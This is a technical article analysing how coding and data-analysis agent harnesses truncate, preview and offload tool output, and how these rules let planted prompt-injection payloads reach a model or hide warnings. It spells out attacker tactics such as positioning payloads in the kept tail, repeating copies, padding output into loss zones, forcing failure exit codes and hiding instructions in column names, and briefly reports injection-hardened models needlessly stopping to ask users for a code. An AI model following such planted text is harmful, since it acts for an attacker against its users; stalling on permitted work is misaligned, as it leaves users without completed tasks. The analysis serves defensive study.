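# Truncated tool outputs and hidden content as channels for prompt injection in LLM agents

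## Tool output, context windows and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given sequence of words. An LLM agent is a system that carries out actions at the model's request, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files, and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as LLMs that use tools autonomously in a loop. The t results reach the model as text and are often long. A software build can print thousands of lines, and a database query can return a whole table. The software around the model therefore shortens many results before the model receives them.

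Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Shortening tool output affects this attack because the rule for what to keep determines which planted text and which warnings reach the model.

### One turn of an agent

The harness is the software around the model. It runs the tools and decides what text goes into each call to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks, for example, for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the harness places the request in a prompt, which is the complete text of one call to the model. The prompt also includes, before the request, the system prompt (standing instructions that set the model's general behaviour), a list of the available tools, and notes about the machine, such as the current folder.

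The model can respond with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends whatever it printed to the prompt as a new item, and calls the model again with the whole prompt. The tool output is the text or data that a tool returns, before any shortening. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

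So the contents of the README are now in the prompt, a few items below the user's own request, and whoever wrote the README has in effect written part of the prompt. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWGUARD*, a paper on a security layer for agents, put the same step into symbols. The history H is a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and a content, which can be any string at all. If a tool f receives the argument q, it returns the output o = f(q), and the history grows by one message:

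H(next) = H · (tool, o)

where the dot means "followed by". No term in this formula checks o. That is the vulnerability which Zhao and colleagues set out to address.

Codex sends the full history with every call, and each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. An output that arrived at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the harness has removed it.

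### Why the harness limits tool output

Models process text as tokens, integers that each stand for a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, including both the prompt and the response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, of which the prompt can take up at most 922,000. An agent can exceed this prompt limit with a hundred tool calls that return 10,000 tokens each, or with a single command that prints a large log file.

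Price becomes a consideration long before the window is full. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, and doubles the input rate for the entire request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* instead sets one rate per token across a million-token window. Under either scheme, the customer pays for a long output again on every later call that includes it. A 50,000-token log that stays in the prompt for 40 further calls adds two million input tokens, which cost $20 at Astra's base rate.

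Caching reduces this cost considerably. If a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation. Astra's rate for such input is $1 per million tokens, so the same log would cost about $2. Caching also makes sampling faster. Bolin explains that the work of sampling from the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation with cache hits, and with the square of the length without them. But because the match must be exact from the start of the prompt, a harness that goes back to trim an old output loses the cached computation for everything after it. This is a reason to shorten an output when it first arrives, before anyone can know which parts will matter.

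Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the finding that a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in its context window rises. It attributes this partly to the transformer architecture behind current LLMs, in which every token can attend to every other. This gives n² pairwise relations for n tokens, so a thousand tokens have a million pairs and a hundred thousand have ten billion. Anthropic's other explanation is that long sequences are rarer than short ones in the training data.

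*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed fixed while the material the agent had to go through grew from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Each model attempted 75 variants at each size. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 14.7%. Some of that fall occurred because the model's window held only 200,000 tokens and the test harness dropped the oldest text when the window overflowed. But Gemini 3 Flash, whose window held more than a million tokens, also fell, from 64.0% to 17.3%. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

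Length itself may not be the cause. A mailbox with more messages takes longer to read, but it also contains more items to process, and each is another chance to make a mistake. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two effects by holding the number of operations constant and varying how much of the history the model received. Shortening the history made performance worse. For each doubling of the number of steps, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 with a shortened history and by 0.44 with the full one. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives failure, and warns that naive truncation is likely to backfire.

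The experiment used synthetic tasks and mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. More importantly, the shortened condition removed the agent's own earlier working, which is different from losing the middle of a build log. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, report substantial gains from several methods of managing context, including removing stale tool results. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which text is removed. A harness has to limit the size of tool output, and dropping the wrong text can do damage even without an attacker.

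### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, the assumed attacker was the user, who typed something to make an application ignore its developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone with no access to the application can also attack it by placing instructions in material it is likely to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page steered the model even when it was invisible to the user. They also describe multi-stage attacks, in which a short piece of planted text, or payload, directs the model to fetch a larger one from elsewhere.

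In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection works by comparing it with an older attack. The article describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then appends the CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Attackers have long done something similar by typing commands in SQL, the language of databases, into form fields. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database never interprets the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. The instructions and the CV arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of it.

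Prompts do have some structure. In OpenAI's interface, each message has a role that, as Bolin explains, indicates how much weight its content should have, with "system" at the top. Training can make a model follow this ranking most of the time. But this behavior is learned, and nobody can list its exceptions in advance, whereas the database's separation of instructions from data holds for every input. David C sees such measures as an attempt to impose that separation on a technology that lacks it, and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

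The usual measure of how often these attacks work is the attack success rate. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) define it in *RAISED* as the share of injected episodes in which the attacker achieves their goal, such as an unintended tool call or a disclosure of data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants payloads in the tool outputs of simulated environments, they measured a rate of 39.5% for a Gemma model without any defence. Larger commercial models tend to do much better. Zhao and colleagues tested five state-of-the-art models on AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, and even without added protection these resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks. These results may understate the risk, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts chosen without regard to the model under test, while a real attacker can revise a payload until it works.

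Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises scans of the public web by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. The scans found prompt injection payloads designed to steal API keys, delete files and, in one case, make a PayPal payment with all the transaction details specified. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, and the relative increase gives little indication of how often a given agent will encounter a payload.

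An agent cannot resist prompt injection by ignoring every instruction in a tool output, because it needs some of those instructions to complete its task. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of an agent changing a password, which has to follow a web page's instruction to enter a code from the user's inbox. They found that some models trained by earlier methods to resist injection stopped at this step and asked the user for the code, although they could retrieve it themselves and had been told to finish the task without help. An attack success rate means little on its own, since a model that gives up early will score very well, so Dhouib and colleagues also report how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

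### What the attacker controls

These two papers use nearly the same threat model (what an attacker can and cannot do), and it is the right one for attacks through shortened output. The attacker controls some of the text that a tool returns, such as a web page, an email, a code comment, or the lines a third-party package prints during installation. The attacker does not control the model, the system prompt, the user's request or the harness. In the notation above, the attacker can only turn o into an altered output o′.

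This excludes users who attack their own assistant. It also excludes malicious tool descriptions and malicious skill files (reusable instructions that extend an agent), because neither arrives as the result of a tool call. Zhao and colleagues treat these two channels separately.

Two further assumptions about the attacker matter when the harness truncates tool output. An attacker who cannot change the harness may still know how it behaves. For example, the code of the Codex command-line tool is public, so anyone can look up where it cuts. An attacker who controls some of the text can usually also control how much of it there is. A package that prints one line during installation can as easily print five hundred, and so push other lines into the part that the harness drops.

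### The view

A view is the part of a tool output that a given reader receives, and readers of the same output can have different views. Suppose a coding agent runs a build that prints a 1,000-line log, and the harness passes the model only the first 100 and last 100 lines. The developer may see only the last screenful in a terminal, while a security scanner may process all 1,000 lines or just the 200 that the model received. Views of a web page can also differ. According to Help Net Security, attackers shrink text to a single pixel or put it in HTML comments. A person looking at the page will miss this text, but a model given the page's source will receive it.

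If v stands for the harness's shortening rule, the step that adds a tool output to the history becomes:

H(next) = H · (tool, v(o))

The model now receives only v(o), so it cannot distinguish two logs with the same first and last 100 lines, however much the 800 lines in between differ.

The lines kept after truncation can carry an injection. A package that an attacker controls might print, among the last 100 lines, that the build is incomplete and that running a certain script will fix it. Build tools routinely print such advice, and an agent is often right to follow it.

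Truncation can also hide important information from the model. Line 500 might show that the test suite never ran, while the last line contains a success message. If line 500 is dropped, the model sees only the success message. The missing 800 lines might also contain a payload that a scanner misses because it checks only what the model sees. That payload could reach the model later if the agent goes back to the full log.

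## How agent software shortens tool output

In the 1,000-line build log from earlier, each line has 60 characters, including the line break, so the log has 60,000. Line 1 contains the command and the compiler version, line 500 shows that the tests never ran, and the last line is a success message. If the harness allows 12,000 characters per tool output, 200 of these lines fit. The table shows what the model then receives under each common method.

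| Method | What the harness does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | Keeps the first 12,000 characters | Lines 1–200 |
| Tail only | Keeps the last 12,000 characters | Lines 801–1,000 |
| Head-and-tail | Keeps 6,000 characters from each end | Lines 1–100 and 901–1,000 |
| Line-length cap | Keeps the first 500 characters of every line | The whole log, because no line is that long |
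| Offloading | Stores the whole log and puts a handle and a preview in the prompt | The handle and, with a 4,000-character preview, lines 1–66 |
| Summary | Asks a model to write a shorter text | A new paragraph, which may or may not mention line 500 |

### Keeping the beginning, the end, or both

Head-only truncation suits text whose beginning is needed to understand the rest. A database table, for example, begins with its column names, and the rows mean little without them. Tail-only truncation suits commands that stop on an error, because the error message is then among the last lines. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, the documentation of an add-on for the agent framework Pydantic AI, recommends keeping the head for headers and schemas and the tail for build and test output. Its sample configuration keeps the head of file reads and the tail of shell commands. For tools without their own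 setting, truncation keeps both ends.

A tail is also easy to collect while a command is still running. *Bash tool runtime*, a page on the internals of a small coding agent, describes a buffer that holds the latest 50 KB of output and discards older text as new text arrives. This buffer would hold more than 800 lines of the example log, including the success message but not the compiler version. The agent can also write the full output to a file.

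Head-and-tail truncation keeps both the opening and the final error but drops the middle. If the harness divides its budget evenly, the dth line from the nearer end appears only when the budget is at least 2d lines. Showing line 500 of a 1,000-line log requires a budget of 500 lines with head-only truncation, 501 with tail-only truncation, and 1,000 (the entire log) with head-and-tail truncation.

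Some harnesses cut much more, but only when the context window overflows. According to *Context Offloader*, the documentation of a plugin for the Strands Agents framework, the framework's default is to reduce tool results to their first and last 200 characters after a model call fails because the prompt is too long. For the example log, that leaves three lines and part of a fourth from each end.

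### Very long lines

A limit on the number of lines does not shorten output that is all on one line. Such output is common because web developers "minify" JavaScript by removing its line breaks, and programs often write JSON, a text format for structured data, in the same compact way. A line-length cap shortens it by keeping only the first c characters of every line. This preserves the file name and line number, which a compiler usually puts at the start, but drops whatever comes late in a long line. The cap does not limit total output, because any number of short lines can pass through unchanged, so a harness needs a second limit.

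Single-line output is also hard to preview. Shelley, a coding agent, saves large outputs to a file and shows the first and last lines. According to the code change *bash*, Shelley shows no preview when a large output has fewer than three lines, on the assumption that it is probably binary data or a single long line, so the model receives only the size and the file path.

Cutting JSON also makes it invalid, whichever end the harness keeps, because the opening or closing brackets are missing. A program that tries to parse it will fail, so Pydantic prefers to store or summarise structured results.

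### Summaries by a model

A summary can include line 500 even though no fixed rule based on position would keep it. Whether it does depends on the summarising model and its instructions. Pydantic offers summaries as one of three ways to reduce a tool result. Each summary requires an extra model call, which goes to the agent's own model by default. A sample configuration truncates results once they reach 5,000 characters, summarises them at 20,000 and stores them at 100,000.

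In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude requests a web page with the WebFetch tool and supplies a prompt that describes what to extract. Claude Code converts the page from HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, and for most pages passes it with the prompt to a separate model call. Claude then receives only the answer from that call. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design" and warns that information may be missing from an answer only because the prompt did not ask about it. For example, if Claude asks for a library's installation command, the answer may leave out the notice above it that the library is obsolete. Claude can get the unprocessed page by running the download program `curl` in the shell.

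Subagents shorten text in a similar way. A subagent is a second agent that works on part of a task in its own context window. In Claude Code, the main agent receives the subagent's final result but not the tool outputs behind it. A subagent might run the build, read all 1,000 lines of output and report in one sentence that the build succeeded.

With any of these methods, a model reads the long, untrusted text to shorten it, so a payload on line 500 of the log would reach that model even if the main agent never saw the line.

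### Offloading step by step

Offloading stores the full output outside the prompt and gives the model a handle for fetching it. Pydantic and Strands Agents document the procedure in enough detail to show how it would handle the example log.

The harness measures a tool's output before adding it to the history. Pydantic offloads results of 10,000 characters or more by default. Strands Agents sets the threshold at 2,500 tokens, which is about the same length if a token averages four characters. The example log is six times that length, so both would offload it.

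Next, the harness stores the complete text. Pydantic writes a separate file for each tool call and each retry, and keeps the files indefinitely unless the developer sets an age limit. Strands Agents lets the developer store the text in memory, on the local disk or in Amazon's S3 storage service. It permanently deletes any entry that goes unused for 20 cycles of the agent loop, so an agent that returns to the log an hour later may find that its handle no longer works.

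The handle is a short string that the model must supply later to read the file. A model under an attacker's influence could supply a different string to try to read something else on the machine. Pydantic guards against this by resolving every handle inside one storage folder and rejecting any that lead outside it. Agents that share the folder can still read each other's files, which the developers intend because a later agent may need an earlier one's results.

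The harness then replaces the output in the prompt with the handle and a preview of limited length. Strands Agents uses the first 1,000 tokens by default, so the model would see about 66 lines of the log. For structured data, Pydantic adds a one-line outline of the top level. Deep Agents, an agent framework by LangChain, shows the beginning and end of the output, which would let the model see the success message. Its message to the model includes the path of the stored file and advice to read only part of the file at a time.

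The model reads the stored output by making another tool call. In Pydantic's version, it gives the handle, an offset (where to start) and a limit (how many lines to return). An offset of 400 and a limit of 200 would return the middle of the log, including line 500. The model can also count from the end or search for an exact string. Strands Agents accepts search patterns as well as line ranges, and returns five lines of context around each match unless the model sets a different number. Both frameworks cap the size of what comes back so that a single request can't put the entire log into the prompt.

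Reading by line number only works if the stored text is split into lines. By default, Pydantic stores structured data as compact JSON, which has no line breaks. The developers point out that the first page then contains the whole object and the second page is empty. Since the reading tool also caps its output, the agent may be unable to read part of a very large object. The developers offer two other layouts, with either one field or one record per line. These layouts also escape some unusual Unicode characters that some programs treat as line breaks, which would shift every later line number.

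Pydantic describes offloading as lossless, which is true of the stored file. If the store rejects the file, the harness truncates the output instead. Even when offloading succeeds, the model works from the preview until it decides to read more, and Strands Agents warns that the model may miss an answer deep in the text. In the example log, the first 66 lines are ordinary compiler messages that give the model no reason to look at line 500.

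### Limits in Codex

In 2025, Codex used head-and-tail truncation with limits of 256 lines and 10,000 bytes. When output exceeded the line limit, Codex kept the first 128 lines and the last 128. OpenAI replaced this code in *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)*, where it appears as deleted lines. According to a comment there, Codex shortened only the text for the model, and client programs still received the full stream.

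The code calculated the number of missing lines from the line limit alone, even when the byte limit removed more. For the example log, the line limit would keep 256 lines, or 15,360 bytes, and the byte limit would then reduce these to about 166. The notice to the model would have listed 744 lines as missing when the real number was about 834. One of OpenAI's own tests for the old code contains the same error. It used 2,500 lines of 62 bytes each and required the notice to count 2,244 as omitted, which would leave 256 lines, but 10,000 bytes hold only 161 lines of that length.

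Kellogg, in *codex truncated tool calls*, quotes a complaint by the programmer Mario Zechner. Zechner said the rule had been in force since August and blamed it for the model going in circles. Kellogg was less sure that it did much harm in practice. He had seen GPT-5 in Codex request small ranges of a file instead of printing all of it, and a model that works this way rarely reaches the limit. That argument applies to files, but a model usually cannot know in advance how much a build will print.

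The replacement has a single budget, in bytes or tokens, and still keeps the beginning and end of the output. It estimates tokens at four bytes each instead of running a tokenizer. This is a reasonable average for English, but a Chinese character takes three bytes, so the same budget covers far fewer Chinese characters. OpenAI's catalogue of model settings gave GPT-5.2-Codex a limit of 10,000 tokens, and OpenAI used the same limit for GPT-5.3-Codex. At four bytes per token, that is 40,000 bytes, or about 333 lines from each end of the example log. The model would now receive two thirds of the log, but still not line 500.

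Users can change the limit. In OpenAI's *Override truncation policy at model info level (#8856)*, the setting `tool_output_token_limit` overrides the model's own value. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* sets it to 12,000 tokens as an example, not as the default.

Version 0.152.0 of Codex CLI, released on 1 September 2026, added separate limits for individual tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside services. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable*, explains that a code search over a large repository may need 80,000 tokens to return complete matches, while a list of 40 chat channels needs fewer than 2,000, so a single limit would be too low for the search or too high for the list. Vaughan also explains that a hook, a program that the user attaches to a point in the agent's loop, can inspect or rewrite the full MCP result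 before Codex truncates it for the model.

### Limits in Claude Code

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* described a single limit for shell output and said that the harness cut the middle out of anything longer. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Tools reference*, depend on whether the command succeeded.

If the tool call succeeded, the harness puts up to about 30,000 characters of output directly in the prompt. It offloads longer output, saving it to a file of up to 64 MiB and giving Claude the path and a short preview of the beginning. The example log would be long enough to be offloaded, so Claude would see its first lines and would have to open the file to reach the skipped tests or the success message.

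If the command failed, the harness gives Claude at most about 10,000 characters of output. It removes the middle of longer output, leaving around 83 lines at each end of a log like the example. It does not provide a file path, so to read the rest, Claude has to run the command again and redirect the output to a file. Pydantic, by contrast, always gives the model the full message when a tool raises an error, because the model may need the details to recover.

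The excerpt from a failed command may not include the real end of the output. Claude Code first reads the output back from a working file, by default up to 30,000 characters, and cuts the excerpt from what it has read. Anthropic does not specify which part of a longer file Claude Code reads. If it reads the beginning, the "tail" for the example log would end at line 500 and omit the final error. Users can raise the limit to as much as 150,000 characters.

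Claude Code uses the exit code, a number that every command returns when it finishes, to determine whether the command succeeded. By convention, 0 means success. Claude Code also accepts 1 as a valid result from certain commands, such as `grep`, which returns 1 when it finds no matches. Any other command that returns 1 counts as a failure, even if nothing went wrong. A program's author chooses its exit code, so an attacker's installation script could return 1 and leave Claude with an excerpt of the output and no stored file.

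Claude Code's file-reading tool returns the first page of a long file with a notice that the view is partial. For Claude Opus 4.6 and older models, a partial read does not meet the requirement to read a file before editing it. The tool that finds files by name returns at most 100 results.

Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) introduced a Claude Code setting that lets an MCP server's developer raise the output limit for a tool to as much as 500,000 characters. Database schemas and full file listings that the harness would previously have moved to a file can now stay in the prompt. This is convenient for large, legitimate results, but it lets the party that supplies the text influence how much of it reaches the model. In Codex, the user controls the equivalent setting.

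### The prompt as a program variable

Offloading moves only a single large result out of the prompt. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the idea to the entire input. Its system loads the input into a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code to print a slice, search for a word, or divide the text and pass the parts to further model calls. These further calls make the method recursive.

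With the example log, the model might print the first 2,000 characters, recognise a build log, and then search the variable for lines containing "test". The search would find line 500 without printing the 499 lines before it. A model with an offloaded file can do the same, but the harness determines which part of the text it sees first. In a recursive language model, the code that the model writes determines this too.

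A model can still print the whole variable, so the harness limits how much printed text it returns. This truncation loses less than truncating the original output would, because the variable stays in memory and the model can print a different part of it. Further model calls return summaries, and the model that requested them has to go back to the variable to find what they left out.

The cut no longer falls at a fixed position, so an attacker can't look up in the source code which 12,000 characters the model will print. But the attacker may have written the first text the model prints, and that text can influence what the model searches for next.

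### Output that the agent cannot recover

An offloading harness has two length thresholds, even if its developers think of them as one. It shortens what the model sees when an output is longer than s characters, and it saves the full text when the output is longer than f characters. If f is larger than s, an output whose length n falls between them loses n − s characters, because the harness shortens it without saving the full text.

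This happened in the command-line version of Cursor, a coding agent. In the forum thread *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a user of the version dated 11 June 2026 reported that it cut shell output at 20,000 characters but saved the full text to a file only if the output exceeded 40,000. Someone replied to confirm the diagnosis and said they had reported the bug internally, but gave no date for a fix. An output of 30,000 characters lost 10,000 of them, and one of 40,000 lost half, while the agent could read anything longer in full from the file. The example log, at 60,000 characters, would have been saved in full, but a 500-line version of it would have lost about 167 lines.

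Running the command again does not always help, because a failed test may pass the second time, and an agent should not repeat a database migration just to read its messages. The reply on the forum instead suggests redirecting the output to a file from the start, which the agent must do before it knows how long the output will be. The user planned to add this step to the instructions for one recurring task but expected most other cases to be too unpredictable for it. An attacker who can add lines to the output could also pad a short log until its length falls between the two thresholds.

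Saving the text does not help either if the agent cannot open the file. Another Cursor thread, *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, concerns MCP results of more than 100,000 characters. Cursor saved these to a temporary file, but its built-in reading tool could not handle files that large. When the agent used reading tools connected through MCP, Cursor also saved their output to temporary files. Pydantic avoids this loop by exempting its reading tool's output from further reduction. The advice on the Cursor forum was to filter the data inside the MCP tool, before the harness receives it.

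## How a shortened view can carry an instruction

A harness that truncates tool output by position treats an attacker's text like any other. Whether a payload reaches the model depends on the payload's length and position, and on how much the harness keeps at each end of the output. Anyone who knows these numbers can predict whether the payload will get through.

### When a payload survives truncation

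Suppose a tool returns n characters, and the harness keeps the first h (the head) and the last t (the tail). A payload of L characters begins at offset a, counted from 0, so a is also the number of characters before it. The payload reaches the model whole if it ends inside the head or begins inside the tail:

a + L ≤ h  or  a ≥ n − t

Setting t to zero gives the condition for head-only truncation, and setting h to zero gives the condition for tail-only truncation. The head-only condition also applies to a preview that shows the beginning of a stored file.

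If a 100,000-character output is cut to its first and last 5,000 characters, a 200-character payload at a random offset survives whole about 9.6% of the time. The payload can begin at 99,801 offsets, and it survives whole at the first 4,801 and the last 4,801. At another 398 offsets, the cut goes through the payload and the model receives a fragment. A payload at the very beginning or end always survives.

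In this example, a payload survives in the tail if no more than 4,800 characters follow it, however long the output is. For the build log from earlier, with 6,000 characters kept at each end, the limit is 5,800 characters, or about 96 lines. A package whose installation script runs near the end of the build could easily print a payload within that limit.

An attacker with less control over position can repeat the payload. If the copies land at independent random offsets, at least one survives truncation about 64% of the time with ten copies and 87% with twenty. An attacker who doesn't know which end of the output the harness keeps can put a copy at each end.

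Truncation also increases a surviving payload's share of what the model reads. The 200 characters make up 0.2% of the full output but 2% of the 10,000 characters that remain. A payload at a random offset survives only about a tenth of the time, but its share is then ten times larger, so its average share stays about the same. Truncation therefore helps only an attacker who can choose where the payload goes.

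This analysis follows from the truncation rule and was not tested on any model. A larger share does not prove a higher attack success rate. A model might follow the payload just as often at a share of 0.2%, or might more easily detect an out-of-place instruction in a shorter text.

### What a preview contains

Agents that analyse data often receive a description of a table before they run any code on it. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), the description lists the number of rows and columns and, for each column, the name, data type and count of non-empty entries. It also includes statistics for numerical columns, the most common values of the others, and a random sample of rows. The prompt in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) includes the start of the file and the range and unique values of its columns. In *BIRD-RL*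 (2026), a model that writes database queries receives the schema (the structure of the tables) with sample data and column descriptions.

These descriptions are short even when the table is huge, so the chance that an attacker's text appears in one depends more on which parts of the table the harness shows than on the table's length.

| Part of the object | How an attacker's text gets into the preview |
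|---|---|
| First rows | The attacker's record comes first, for example because the table lists the newest records first |
| Random sample of rows | By chance: if the attacker wrote a tenth of a large table, a sample of five rows includes at least one of theirs 41% of the time |
| Most common values | The attacker submits the same text many times |
| Column names | The attacker supplies the file |
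| Column descriptions | The attacker can edit the table's documentation |
| File names | The attacker adds a file to a folder or archive that the agent lists |
| JSON keys | The attacker runs the service that returns the JSON, or the service uses names chosen by its users as keys |
| Printed form of an object | The attacker wrote the code that prints the object, or the values inside it |

Column names are the most dependable of these, because a preview normally includes them however long the table is. Cells are less dependable. By default, pandas, the usual Python library for tables, prints only the first and last five rows of a long table and shortens each cell to 50 characters, so a 200-character payload in one cell would arrive incomplete. A harness that writes the same rows into the prompt by another method may not shorten the cells at all.

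The instructions around a preview can add to its authority. *GRACE* (2026), a system in which several agents answer questions about data frames (tables in pandas), tells an agent to treat the description of the data frame as the only definitive source of truth about it. This instruction is probably meant to stop the model from inventing columns, and it concerns facts about the table, not commands. But whoever supplied the file may have written some of what the description presents as fact. The preview's position also matters. In LangChain's message for large results, the framework's directions for reading the stored file come first, and the sample of the result follows directly.

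*InData* (2025) restricted what the model could see by giving it a fixed set of data-analysis tools. It removed a tool called `sample_rows`, partly because that tool returned actual rows of data, which closed one route for a payload. The example tools still include one that lists the columns in a file, and a model can hardly analyse a table without knowing their names. A payload could therefore still reach the model in a column name.

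### Instructions planted in tables

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job website with a chatbot to test whether text in a database could steer the chatbot's answers to other users. In the chatbot, GPT-3.5 turned a user's question into a database query, LangChain ran the query and added the result to the prompt, and GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer.

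Anyone who posted a job could write its description. In one description, the attacker told the model to report that there were no jobs. When another user asked for the descriptions of existing jobs, a version of the chatbot that could make only one query gave the false answer in all 30 runs. Against an agent version that could make several queries, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs. In the other runs, the agent either left out the malicious entry or listed it with the rest.

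A second description led the agent to replace another user's email address with the attacker's. The agent then answered the original question and omitted the malicious posting, so the person asking would have noticed nothing. The attack worked in every run with GPT-3.5, but Pedro and colleagues could not reproduce it with GPT-4. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

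The payload in these tests arrived in a query result, not in the sample rows that some prompts contain from the start. The test table was so small that the query returned every posting. On a real job site, whether the payload arrived would depend on the row limit. LangChain's prompt told the model to request a limited number of rows unless the user asked for a specific number, and suggested sorting them so that the most informative came first.

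An attacker can exploit sorting to get an entry into a shortened list of results. In one of Pedro and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the five best-paid jobs in London, and the chatbot sorts by salary to answer. An attacker could post a job with an absurdly high salary so that it always appears in the top five. The query returns job titles but not descriptions, so the payload would have to be in the title.

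The CSV Agent in Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications, answered questions about a table. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), the agent inserted the file's column names and data types directly into the system prompt, asked the model for Python code and ran that code on the server. A filter checked the code for forbidden operations, but an attacker could get around it and run any command. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, and version 3.1.0 fixes it.

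The attack GitLab describes uses the user's question, not a column name. Corgea's *Flowise*, an advisory on a related flaw in the same function, attributes that flaw to untrusted data in the prompt, which the function built from the column names, data types and user's input. A column name written by an attacker would have entered the same system prompt as the question. This makes an attack through column names plausible, but it doesn't show that a model would have followed an instruction in one.

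Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested a wider range of attacks on four open-source data-analysis agents and two commercial ones. They wrote 350 payloads around the databases' real table and column names. Their techniques place text in cells, column comments, schema comments and elsewhere. In one example, a note about an accounting adjustment also contains an instruction to export the customer contact list. In another, a planted file states that all revenue figures need multiplying by 1.5, and the agent reports an inflated total. The planted file's text reads like a definition, so a filter that looks for commands might well miss it.

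All six systems were vulnerable to at least five of the eight weaknesses that Wang and colleagues examined. That count includes attacks by users who sent malicious requests to the agent themselves, so it does not measure how often planted text succeeds. A low attack success rate can also mean that the model never received the payload. DataInterpreter was less exposed than the other systems, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its limited functionality. It often failed to connect the task to the database, so the payloads did not reach their target.

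### Rules that select by content

When a harness or a query selects text by its content, an attacker who can't control the position of a payload can still influence whether it is selected. Sorting jobs by salary is a simple case. Retrieval by similarity is a more common one, and *StruPhantom* (Feng and Pan, 2025) provides some evidence about it.

Feng and Pan compared two kinds of agent. A data-frame agent filters or queries the table and puts the result in the prompt. A vector-database agent converts the entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the entries most similar to the question. They planted payloads in random text cells of an 891-row table of Titanic passengers and left the header row unchanged. A search program had reworded the payloads over many rounds to make them more effective.

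With GPT-3.5, payloads that asked for a link to a fictitious website succeeded 12.5% of the time against the data-frame agent and 93.75% of the time against the vector-database agent. Across four models and three attack goals, the vector-database agent had a higher attack success rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, an equal rate in one, and a lower rate in one.

Similarity search may have put the payloads in the prompt more often. The experiment can't confirm this, because the success rate depends on both whether the payload reaches the prompt and whether the model follows it. The two kinds of agent also present the data to the model differently. A small preview can't have been the main route, since five rows would include a given random row only 0.6% of the time, far below most of the success rates for data-frame agents.

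Some harnesses use particular words to determine where to cut. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at first kept only the beginning of an oversized tool result, which dropped any error message at the end. *feat(tool-truncation): use head+tail strategy to preserve errors during truncation*, by jlwestsr and jalehman, changed the rule to keep the end as well if it appears important.

The code searches roughly the last 2,000 characters for words such as "error", "failed" and "fatal", and for "total", "result" and "done", which often appear in a closing summary. A closing brace at the end also counts, since JSON output often ends with one. If the code finds any of these, it gives the tail 30% of the character budget, up to 4,000 characters, and the head gets the rest. Otherwise, the head gets the whole budget.

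With a budget of 12,000 characters, the model would receive about 140 lines from the beginning of the example log and 60 from the end if the last 33 lines contain one of the listed words, such as "done". Otherwise, it would receive about 200 lines from the beginning and none from the end, even if the log ends with "build succeeded".

Under the survival condition, a payload at a random offset in the 100,000-character output, with a budget of 10,000, survives about 9.8% of the time without a tail and 9.6% with one. A payload at the end never survives without a tail but always survives with one, and the attacker can add a tail by including one ordinary word. The tail length t now depends on the output, part of which the attacker writes.

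Fixed head-and-tail truncation would let the same payload through without any special word, so OpenClaw's rule isn't worse in every respect. But OpenClaw's rule also lets an attacker turn the tail off. If the attacker writes the last 2,000 characters and avoids all the listed words, the harness will drop a genuine error message just before that text.

The rule can also fail without an attacker. It matches only whole words, so it misses "errors", "completed" and "TypeError", and it assumes English. AtomCode, another coding agent, had a similar feature for shell output, which its developers removed in April 2026. According to a comment in the code, the feature assumed English error words and the names of particular build tools. AtomCode now uses numerical limits for this output, which keywords cannot change.

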